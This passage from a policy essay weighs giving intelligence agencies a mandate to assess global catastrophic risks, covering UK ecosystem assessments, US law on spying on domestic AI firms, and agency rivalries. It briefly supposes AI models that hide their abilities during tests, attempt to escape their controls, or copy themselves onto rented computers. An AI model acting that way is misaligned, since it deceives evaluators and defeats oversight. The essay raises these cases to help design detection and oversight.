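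The published text was not meant to advance the science and adds little to it. The government described it as "not a scientific report", and it cites published studies and statistics. Officials reviewed the literature and held five exercises with 81 biodiversity experts, who voted on which features of an ecosystem would make its failure most harmful to the United Kingdom. Six regions, including the Amazon, the Congo Basin and the Himalayas, met at least three of the five leading criteria.

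The method was new. Officials looked for a reasonable worst case, stated how likely each outcome was, and then rated their confidence in that judgement separately. They saw a "realistic possibility", which in British intelligence means roughly 40% to just under 50%, that South East Asia's coral reefs and the boreal forests would start to collapse from 2030. The UK imports 40% of its food, and the government judged that the country was unlikely to be able to maintain food security if collapsing ecosystems led countries to compete for supplies, unless it made its food system much more resilient.

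Laurie Laybourn, who runs a think tank on climate risk, told MPs that Britain's existing climate risk assessment does not examine the worst that climate change could do to the country's food security. Seddon (2026), in *Ecosystem collapse recognised as a critical national security issue by UK government*, likewise says it is new to apply the methods used for high-impact security threats to an ecological crisis. Both are right that this approach is useful, because a scientific panel that needs agreement among hundreds of researchers may be slow to describe an unlikely but ruinous outcome.

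However, the government was least confident about the security risks, on which intelligence agencies ought to have most to offer. It had high confidence in the ecological trends and moderate confidence in the human costs. The text also seems to have needed more review. It gives low confidence to its judgement about when reefs and forests might start to collapse, but medium confidence to the same date for reefs alone, and does not explain the difference. *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and UK national security* (Ares, Morter and Bolton, 2026), a briefing for MPs, cautions that the assessment is not comparable to the peer-reviewed work of the IPCC.

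Secret collection could have improved the security part of the assessment. In 2010, heat, drought and fires destroyed 17% of the wheat harvest in western Russia, and Russia banned wheat exports. Prices rose sharply, and food bank use in Britain increased. The assessment cites this as an example of how one failure leads to another. An agency could try to learn which exporters have planned similar bans, what would trigger the bans, and which customers would be exempt.

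The unpublished version may contain more of this. Ares and colleagues cite a report in *The Times* that the published text is an abridgement and that the full version describes tensions between China, India and Pakistan that could lead to nuclear war. ITV News' *Nature loss could cost twice as much as the financial crash* reports a projection that annual GDP could be 12% lower by 2030 than it would otherwise have been. The figure is startling for so near a date, and economists cannot test it without seeing the calculations.

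The assessment seems to have reached people whom earlier science had not. Georgina Chandler of the Zoological Society of London told MPs that the evidence was not new but that officials outside the environment department had brought up the assessment in strategy meetings. The defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament in June that his ministry was integrating it into strategic planning, according to Parallel Parliament's *National Security* (2026). His statement is weak evidence that the ministry will do anything differently. Still, presenting the science as an intelligence assessment got a defence ministry to discuss coral reefs, which counts against Rovner's view that leaders value agencies only for their secrets.

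### Whether a security mandate concentrates power

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, question the prior decision to treat human extinction as a security matter at all. They were responding to the political scientist Nathan Sears, who had proposed a security framework for humanity's survival. Sears relied on securitisation theory, which holds that leaders who successfully present something as a threat to survival can justify exceptional measures that people would not normally accept.

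Sears hoped to use that effect to get governments to act, but Hobson and Corry worry that security measures designed for threats, which are direct and close, could spread without any obvious limit once governments apply them to risks. A risk is a possibility of future harm, and there is always another possibility to guard against. Hobson and Corry's main example is Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, about technologies that could let a few people destroy civilisation. They think its logic leads to worldwide surveillance.

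Hobson and Corry also fear that a "global security elite" would speak for humanity, and that powerful states would present their own interests as everyone's. The British assessment offers some mild support for this concern. Officials chose its six regions for their importance to the United Kingdom, and a Brazilian or Congolese team would have written a different document about the same forests. Sarah Redicker, a social scientist at the University of Exeter, warned MPs that once governments frame an environmental problem as a security issue, the policy often narrows to border control.

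Hobson and Corry do not discuss secrecy, but it would make the problem they describe worse, since outsiders cannot challenge a claim about humanity's survival if they cannot read it. The Environmental Audit Committee asked to see the full British assessment in confidence. The government replied in July 2026 that it had not withheld information from the committee and that it did not comment on speculation about internal work. Laybourn described a "delayed disclosure trap", in which each year of concealment makes the eventual admission more alarming and so gives the government another reason to put it off. In November 2026, according to LondonLovesBusiness' *'Britain is dangerously exposed'*, a House of Lords committee on national resilience told ministers to stop being "squeamish" with the public, because the evidence suggested that honesty led to trust rather than panic.

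The best reply to Hobson and Corry is that a mandate can be narrow and can have civilians in charge. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board shows how this might work. Its technical experts, with authority from Congress, could forbid the training of a dangerous model but could not decide how to use AI against a rival or what to offer in negotiations. A board that can only block unsafe work has limited scope to expand its own power, although she admits that safety and strategy are hard to separate cleanly and leaves the wider problem of concentrated power to others.

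An intelligence mandate can be narrower still. A yearly duty to answer six written questions about foreign pathogen research creates no emergency powers and no new right to read people's messages. Hobson and Corry's argument is much stronger against a framework that makes survival a reason to override ordinary politics than against such a duty. But it gives legislators good reasons to keep new surveillance powers out of the mandate, publish as much of each assessment as they safely can, and let somebody other than the agencies decide how to respond to the findings.

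### Three ways to divide the work

Intelligence agencies could lead the assessment of these risks, as in The Strategist's proposal for Australia, which puts ONI in charge of a national assessment. One office would see the secret and public material together, and its director already briefs the prime minister. This arrangement suits nuclear war, on which most of the important facts are secret. It is a poor fit for volcanoes and climate change because agencies would spend their time summarising other people's science, and Rovner's warnings about duplication and outside scientists' trust would fully apply. It also leaves decisions about what to publish to people who are used to keeping their work secret.

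A second arrangement, close to the Senate's original version of the 2022 Act, puts a civilian body in charge and requires the agencies to contribute. Scientists would write most of the assessment as a public document. The agencies would add whatever they could safely release, and a classified annex on foreign laboratories, nuclear intentions and rival AI projects. The weakness is that a busy agency could contribute as little as possible. The law would have to specify the deadline, the questions and the official who must answer them, and give some of the civilian staff clearance to read the answers.

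Finally, the agencies could keep only the parts that involve hostile actors, such as terrorists seeking a pathogen or a state planning a nuclear strike. This option is cheap and familiar, and needs the least cultural change. MI5's AI centre comes close to it. But hostility is the wrong test, because it would exclude dangers that collection could uncover. A government that hides a laboratory accident to protect its reputation may wish nobody any harm, and neither may a foreign AI company that conceals a model's attempts to escape its controls. Rovner himself would not limit the agencies to hostile actors, since he wants them to look for what governments conceal about outbreaks.

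The second arrangement fits the evidence best, provided that agencies look for any hidden fact that bears on a global catastrophe, whether or not the person hiding it is an enemy. Scientists would handle the rest. Nuclear warning would remain an exception, because the agencies already lead it and civilians could not take it over. On AI, the agencies would cover foreign projects and the risk of misjudging an AI race, while civilian inspectors would deal with domestic companies.

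This depends on a civilian body senior enough to make an intelligence agency answer its questions, and neither country clearly has one. FEMA can invite the DNI to help but cannot insist. In Britain, IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Warns UK Is Underprepared for Cyber Attacks* reports that the Lords committee found that existing plans too often deal with one emergency at a time and that leadership is fragmented. The committee recommended a Cabinet minister responsible solely for resilience and a chief resilience officer ranked with a department's top civil servant. A Cabinet minister could at least ask the Joint Intelligence Committee what it knows about foreign pathogen laboratories and expect a reply.

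## Legal, practical and political obstacles

Foreign intelligence agencies face strict limits on collecting information about their own country's citizens and companies. American companies build many of the most capable AI systems, so the CIA could tell an American official much less about an AI laboratory in California than about a pathogen laboratory abroad. The law is the clearest obstacle to a useful mandate, though probably not the hardest to overcome.

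### Collecting information on American companies

The CIA's governing statute, in Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020), gives its director "no police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions", so the agency can question an AI company but cannot compel it to answer.

Executive Order 12333 sets more detailed limits for all the agencies. It treats any company incorporated in the United States as a US person unless a foreign government directs and controls it. The procedures that agencies must follow for US persons cover ten types of information. One is foreign intelligence, but this means information about foreign governments, organisations and people, or international terrorists. The FBI does most of the foreign intelligence collection inside the country. Other agencies may help when the intelligence is significant, but not to learn about the domestic activities of US persons.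 The CIA may not conduct electronic surveillance in the United States except for training, testing and countering hostile surveillance.

Intelligence agencies can pursue the theft of a dangerous AI model much more easily than they can learn that the model is dangerous. Suppose engineers at an American company discovered that their newest model conceals its abilities during tests. The NSA would not be allowed to intercept their email to find out. If Chinese spies then copied the model, the FBI could investigate the theft and the other agencies could follow the copy abroad.

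Past abuses help explain why these limits are hard to relax. In 1975 the Rockefeller Commission, which President Ford had created to investigate the CIA's domestic activities, examined the agency's mail interception and Operation CHAOS, which gathered information on American protest movements. The commission's *Legal Analysis* held that all the CIA's functions "must relate in some way to foreign intelligence". A mandate that loosened this rule would confirm the fears of those who object to treating extinction as a security matter. Loosening it would also be largely unnecessary, because the order lets agencies keep information that is public or that a company agrees to provide.

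### Three lawful ways to inform the agencies

Trump chose voluntary testing in the White House order he signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order asks for up to 30 days of early access, while a draft had allowed up to 90 and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group.

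Testing a model before release can warn the agencies of a danger while there is still time to act, but a company can decline to take part. *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird, stresses that the order creates no power to license models or clear them before release. The tests are also narrow. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* describes them as measuring "advanced cyber capabilities", which leaves out a model's ability to help someone design a pathogen.

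The White House finished its framework for testing AI models in early August, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). It still had not published the framework in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outside scientists could not check whether the tests were any good. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs purely on "institutional faith".

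Incident reporting, which the Super Intelligence Force is now trying to organise, can reveal dangers that testers miss because nobody has thought to look for them. But a report comes only after the event, and only if the company noticed the problem and was willing to admit it. Governments can make reports compulsory, as some already have for serious incidents, but that doesn't help when a company hasn't noticed the problem.

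The third route is a civilian intermediary, a public body that deals with the companies and passes on what the agencies need. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, already does part of this job. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with fewer safeguards or none, so that evaluators can see what a model can do. Specialists from across government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. An NSA expert could lawfully help examine an American model, because the company has consented and Executive Order 12333 lets agencies lend experts to other departments if the lending agency's general counsel approves.

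A civilian intermediary is the best of these arrangements because it can test for biological dangers as well as hacking, and it puts some distance between the companies and the intelligence agencies. It would be better still if companies also had to send it their incident reports.

The centre's distance from the intelligence agencies could shrink, though. A company that saw the centre as a front for the NSA might share less with it, and the centre has little protection from political pressure. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May that the centre had no permanent legal standing, and that one director, Collin Burns, was pushed out after four days amid White House concern about his ties to Anthropic. Some members of Congress had drafted bills to establish the centre in law, but none had passed. A good bill would also state which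 findings the centre must pass to the agencies and what the agencies may do with them.

### Urgent work and invisible successes

Even when an agency has lawful access to the information, it may not have anyone free to study it. During a war, officials need some questions answered the same day, while questions about engineered pandemics can always be put off. Leaders have little incentive to change this. Suppose a prime minister funds a team that finds a dangerous laboratory abroad and persuades the host government to close it. No pandemic follows, so voters see no benefit, and the opposition asks why the money was not spent on hospitals.

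*Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) reviews research on why governments neglect catastrophic risks and sorts the causes into three levels. Individuals tend to judge probability from past cases, so they give too little weight to events that have never happened. Within organisations, research on climate policy suggests that even well-meaning senior officials struggle to change much while keeping their jobs. At the level of society, whoever creates a risk seldom bears the consequences. For example, a laboratory that publishes a method for making a dangerous virus gets the credit but exposes everyone to the danger.

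Public opinion may not help much. One survey suggests that people do not regard human extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that some would survive, and another suggests that they do not expect extinction within the next 500 years.

Nathan and Hyams also interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy, including officials from the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. Many doubted that existing policies were adequate, and several thought governments act only after a disaster. A UN official responsible for health security told them in early 2020, when Covid-19 was already spreading, that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". A writer of AI policy was "not sure" how governments would respond to a large international crisis involving AI.

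These interviews are suggestive, but 16 people, found partly through the researchers' own contacts, cannot represent all policymakers. People who work on a risk also have some reason to think others neglect it. Still, the interviewees came from different institutions and worked on different technologies, so their agreement is harder to dismiss as a complaint from one department.

The Club of Rome's *Climate security risks and Australia's failure* (2024), an extract from a report by Barrie and colleagues, counts how often Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, mentioned various subjects in speeches and other media appearances up to early March 2024. He referred to China 221 times, climate change 49 times and rising seas twice. The count comes from campaigners and covers only his public remarks, so it is a rough guide, but it suggests that an ambitious analyst would choose to work on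 China rather than climate change.

Some countries have appointed commissioners for future generations, who press lawmakers to consider the long-term effects of legislation. Such a commissioner could ask the agencies each year what they had done about catastrophic risk, but could not give them orders and would probably not see their classified answer. An agency's internal equivalent would be a small team that managers could not reassign during a crisis without telling the oversight committee. Such a team would work better than a commissioner, though managers would be tempted to staff it with the people they could most easily spare.

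### Estimating what has never happened

A protected team would soon have to say how likely a catastrophe is, and a small difference in its annual estimate can greatly change the risk over several decades. The Strategist's estimate for nuclear war is about 1% a year. If that chance stays the same every year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in the 76 years from 2024 to 2100 is about 53% (1 − 0.99^76). At 0.1% a year, it is about 7%.

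| Constant chance per year | Over 4 years | Over 30 years | Over 76 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 26% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 3% | 7% |

The four-year figures also help explain why leaders give the risk so little attention. Even at the higher rate, a president has a 96% chance of finishing a term without a nuclear war, and would get no credit for reducing the danger.

History can't settle which rate is right. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the chance of use had been 1% a year, the chance of avoiding it for those 81 years would have been about 44%. At 0.1% a year, it would have been 92%. The record therefore favours the lower rate by only about two to one, and someone with good reasons for believing the higher rate need not abandon it. The record is stronger evidence against extreme estimates such as 5% a year, which would have left less than a 2% chance of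 avoiding nuclear use for this long.

Uncertainty about the yearly rate also changes the long-term probability. Suppose analysts consider yearly chances of 0.1% and 1.9% equally likely. The average is 1%, but the first rate gives a 7% chance of war by 2100 and the second gives 77%. The overall chance is therefore 42%, compared with 53% if the rate were known to be 1%. An agency that reported only "about 1% a year" would leave out information that planners need.

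Confidence statements can partly show leaders how reliable a probability estimate is. An astronomer estimating the chance of an asteroid impact can count craters and asteroids, while an analyst estimating the chance of nuclear war is mostly judging how frightened people will behave. By labelling the first estimate "high confidence" and the second "low confidence", agencies can warn leaders that new evidence could easily change the second. But the label does not improve the estimate, and a hurried reader may take "low confidence" to mean "unlikely". A range helps more, especially if analysts add whether the best decision changes within it. If a vaccine stockpile is worth buying at both 0.1% and 1%, leaders do not need a more precise estimate to decide.

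Outside forecasters can correct some of an agency's bad habits. They don't depend on its managers for promotion, and averaging many independent guesses removes some individual errors. An agency can score them on questions that will soon have answers, such as whether a country will resume nuclear testing this year, but not on whether civilisation will collapse this century. Skill at the first kind of question may not carry over to the second. Waiting would teach us little, because ten more years without a nuclear war would be about 90% likely if the annual risk were 1% and about 99% likely if it were 0.1%, so forecasters who believed either figure could reasonably claim to have been right. Outside forecasters also cannot see secret reports unless the agency gives them clearances, which would make them less independent.

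*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes relying less on probabilities. It mainly criticises the British risk assessment behind the National Risk Register, which leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those less likely than once in 100,000 years. The second rule would keep a supereruption in the assessment but exclude the three-kilometre asteroid. An estimate of the risk from advanced AI could fall above or below that threshold, depending on which expert supplied it.

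Even a correct ranking may lead to the wrong preparations. Pandemic influenza ranked first on the British register from 2008 to 2020, so officials had identified the right kind of disaster, but they had not planned for a virus that people could spread without symptoms.

Mengesha and colleagues would instead collect many different scenarios and ask what a government must be able to do in each. For example, officials can work out who would detect an unreleased AI model copying itself onto rented computers, which department would take charge and what legal powers the response would need, without agreeing on how likely the scenario is. An intelligence agency could turn the question of detection into an intelligence requirement, and might find that nobody is monitoring for such an event.

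The researchers tested the method on four kinds of AI crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, and AI's use in biological attacks and in cyber attacks. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities they had rated were indispensable, so a single gap could ruin the response. They admit that these results are preliminary, since they rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities, supplied the scores themselves, and had at most two ratings for each. The choice of scenarios can also reintroduce bias. When American emergency planners drew up 15 national scenarios, 12 concerned terrorism, and their list of required capabilities was skewed towards it too.

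### Specialists on loan and findings nobody can read

Few people know enough about both virology and intelligence to write the scenarios, and security vetting makes them harder to hire. In *Intelligence Community*, the chapter on spy agencies in Project 2025's plan, Carmack complains that the agencies lose recruits through "extraordinary delays" and are slow to accept one another's clearances. He wants the DNI to enforce a 48-hour deadline for accepting them. This would help an analyst move from the CIA to a biosecurity office, but it would not help a university scientist who has never had a clearance.

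Borrowing experts is quicker than hiring them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that most of the National Intelligence Council's staff were career officers on loan from other agencies. This gave a small office expertise it could never have afforded, but also left it vulnerable.

Bill Pulte, who became acting DNI that month, asked managers to rank their staff to help decide who could go. By July ODNI had fired some people and sent a larger number back to their home agencies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, which described a "hollowing out" of the council. An office for catastrophic risk that depended on biologists on loan could disappear the same way, without anyone deciding to abolish it. Permanent posts for two or three specialists would protect the core of the work, though their knowledge would become outdated if they never returned to a laboratory.

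Secrecy can also keep the specialists' warnings from the people who would have to prepare for a catastrophe. Most of those people run hospitals, ports, power stations and farms, and very few have security clearances. In Australia, state governments run the public hospitals and most of the emergency services, so a warning can reach the prime minister without reaching anyone who orders vaccines or fuel.

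The government has never published ONI's assessment of climate risks, which the Australian Security Leaders Climate Group considered the government's most valuable work on climate security. By May 2024, ministers had ignored several requests to release even its main findings. The group's extract, which the Club of Rome republished, describes the assessment as "buried" and says that ministers had made no significant announcement on climate and security since ONI finished it.

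The group wants more action on climate change, and its members may not have read the assessment they praise. The government may also have had a good reason not to publish it. An honest assessment of climate risks in Asia and the Pacific would probably name neighbouring governments that might fall, and publishing it could damage relations with them. That is a reason to remove some passages, but it hardly explains why the government withheld even the main findings.

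Agencies can avoid much of this by writing for release from the start. Analysts would first write a version that any hospital manager could read, then put the names of sources and fragile governments in a secret annex. A statute could set a deadline for publishing the public version, so a minister could suppress it only by breaking or changing the law. The weakness of this approach is that readers cannot tell how much the government took out. The published text of Britain's assessment of ecosystems, for example, may have omitted the most alarming judgements about security.

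### The DNI's weak hold on the agencies

In the United States, the job of organising such an assessment would naturally fall to the DNI, who has less power than the title suggests. George W. Bush's administration first proposed putting the CIA director under the DNI's "authority, direction, and control". Under the law Congress passed in 2004, the CIA director "shall report to" the DNI, but the DNI has no explicit power to direct the CIA. The Defense Department also kept considerable influence over the intelligence agencies it houses.

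Robert Gates, Bush's choice for the first DNI, turned the job down for this reason. Carmack quotes him as saying that the new law "weakened the leadership of the community" and left the DNI with "no troops", meaning that other officials controlled the spies, analysts and satellites, and with no real new power over budgets or staff. Gates had been CIA director and knew what the job lacked, but Carmack quotes him second-hand and in support of a partisan plan.

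A DNI who wanted more work on engineered pathogens would quickly run into these limits. According to Carmack, the DNI has trouble moving money when priorities change, and agencies that dislike a decision can appeal to the White House budget office or Congress, or wait for the next DNI. The CIA and the Pentagon could therefore be slow to follow instructions issued under a mandate addressed only to the DNI.

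Disputes between intelligence agencies can become serious enough to disrupt joint assessments. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard resigns as director of national intelligence* (2026) reported in May that Gabbard's office had been feuding with the CIA for months. A June 2026 Reuters article, published in Daily Sabah as *Intelligence feud erupts between CIA, ODNI*, cited four anonymous sources who said the CIA had stopped contributing to some National Intelligence Council assessments, including some on the war with Iran.

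The second, NDTV's *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump* from 3 November, says that the CIA stopped co-writing the council's assessments in 2025 but continued to share intelligence with the council and work with it on some reports. The CIA replied that it "participates fully" in the council's work, and an ODNI official said that the number of assessments was close to normal. Another version of the article, which Drudge Retort excerpted, adds that the CIA had begun co-writing some assessments again in recent months. Most likely, the CIA largely withdrew in 2025 and had partly returned by late 2026.

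CIA officials accused a task force that Gabbard had created in April 2025 of bypassing the usual rules for sharing and declassifying intelligence, while ODNI officials said the CIA had blocked its access to information. Gabbard also removed the two CIA officers who led the council, and later revoked 37 people's clearances in a way that exposed an undercover officer. Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, had to intervene several times.

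John Ratcliffe ran the CIA throughout. As DNI in Trump's first term, he had complained that earlier DNIs led the intelligence community "only on paper" and gave in to the CIA. The office a person holds seems to affect such disputes more than his views on how the agencies should cooperate do.

This kind of dispute could badly damage assessments of catastrophic risk. An assessment of engineered pandemics would need the CIA's informants, the NSA's intercepts and the military medical centre's knowledge of disease. If each agency wrote separately, nobody would notice that a purchase order in one report explained an illness in another, even if every report was competent. Two former officials and one current official also told Reuters that some analysts have become careful not to contradict the White House. A joint assessment might therefore avoid the most important judgement even if every agency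 took part.

Carmack would strengthen the DNI by amending Executive Order 12333 to clarify how much money and how many staff the DNI can move. In the amended order, the president would also direct the DNI to address "emerging but catastrophic threats such as those posed by bioweapons". That is close to an explicit mandate on one global catastrophic risk, in a conservative plan that contains little else on the subject. This suggests the idea could attract support from both parties. But the mandate's force would depend on the president's willingness to settle disputes in the DNI's favour, as Gates had warned.

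Congress could reduce this dependence by naming the agencies that must contribute and requiring the assessment to record any disagreement. The CIA would then have to explain a refusal to the committees that approve its budget. However, a legal duty to contribute would not guarantee a good contribution, and a feuding agency might send only what it had already published.

### Which mandates survive a change of government

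An executive order is the quickest way to strengthen the DNI, but presidents can easily revoke their predecessors' orders, as Trump did with Biden's 2023 order on AI. Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security lasted longer. It remained formally in place for more than sixteen months under Trump, who rejected much of Biden's approach to AI, until he replaced it and its accompanying guidance in June 2026 (Edwards 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). However, officials may stop reading guidance long before it is revoked.

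The Defense Department's copy of the White House's *Executive Order 12333* (1981) lists its most recent amendment as July 2008, so Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden all governed under the same text. A paragraph on catastrophic risk in that order would probably last longer than a separate order, because a new president who wanted to remove it would have to amend a document that the agencies rely on.

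Laws last longer than most orders, but the work a law requires may stop while the law remains in force. Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* describes how the Trump administration removed senior intelligence officials, reorganised offices and reassigned analysts, and notes that "No related laws have been changed." Between May and August 2026, ODNI had three heads, Gabbard, Pulte and Clayton, under the same president. A mandate therefore has to survive changes of director as well as elections.

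Offices without a legal basis sometimes survive a change of government. The Commerce Department's testing centre began under Biden in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Trump's officials renamed it and criticised the previous approach, but Tom's Hardware found that its main work, testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, had stayed largely the same. The new administration also wanted to know what the models could do, and the companies valued having a single place to deal with. The name apparently mattered less than keeping the work, so advocates of a mandate might accept whatever title a new government prefers, whether that is "biodefence", "resilience" or "super intelligence", as long as the assessment still covers the same questions and reaches the same readers.

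The most durable form of mandate is probably a law that requires a dated, recurring assessment, lists the questions it must answer, and sends it to a legislature that holds a hearing on it. The record on climate change suggests that topics the law doesn't name can be dropped from such a report. A hostile director could still answer the listed questions badly, but would have to do so in front of people who had read the previous edition.

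A duty set out in Australian law would be harder to repeal than one created by a US executive order, because an Australian government needs the Senate's agreement to change a law and seldom has a majority there. But the duty might become a formality without being repealed. If the law required ONI to send its assessment only to the prime minister, ONI could submit a few cursory pages every three years, and nobody outside the government would know.
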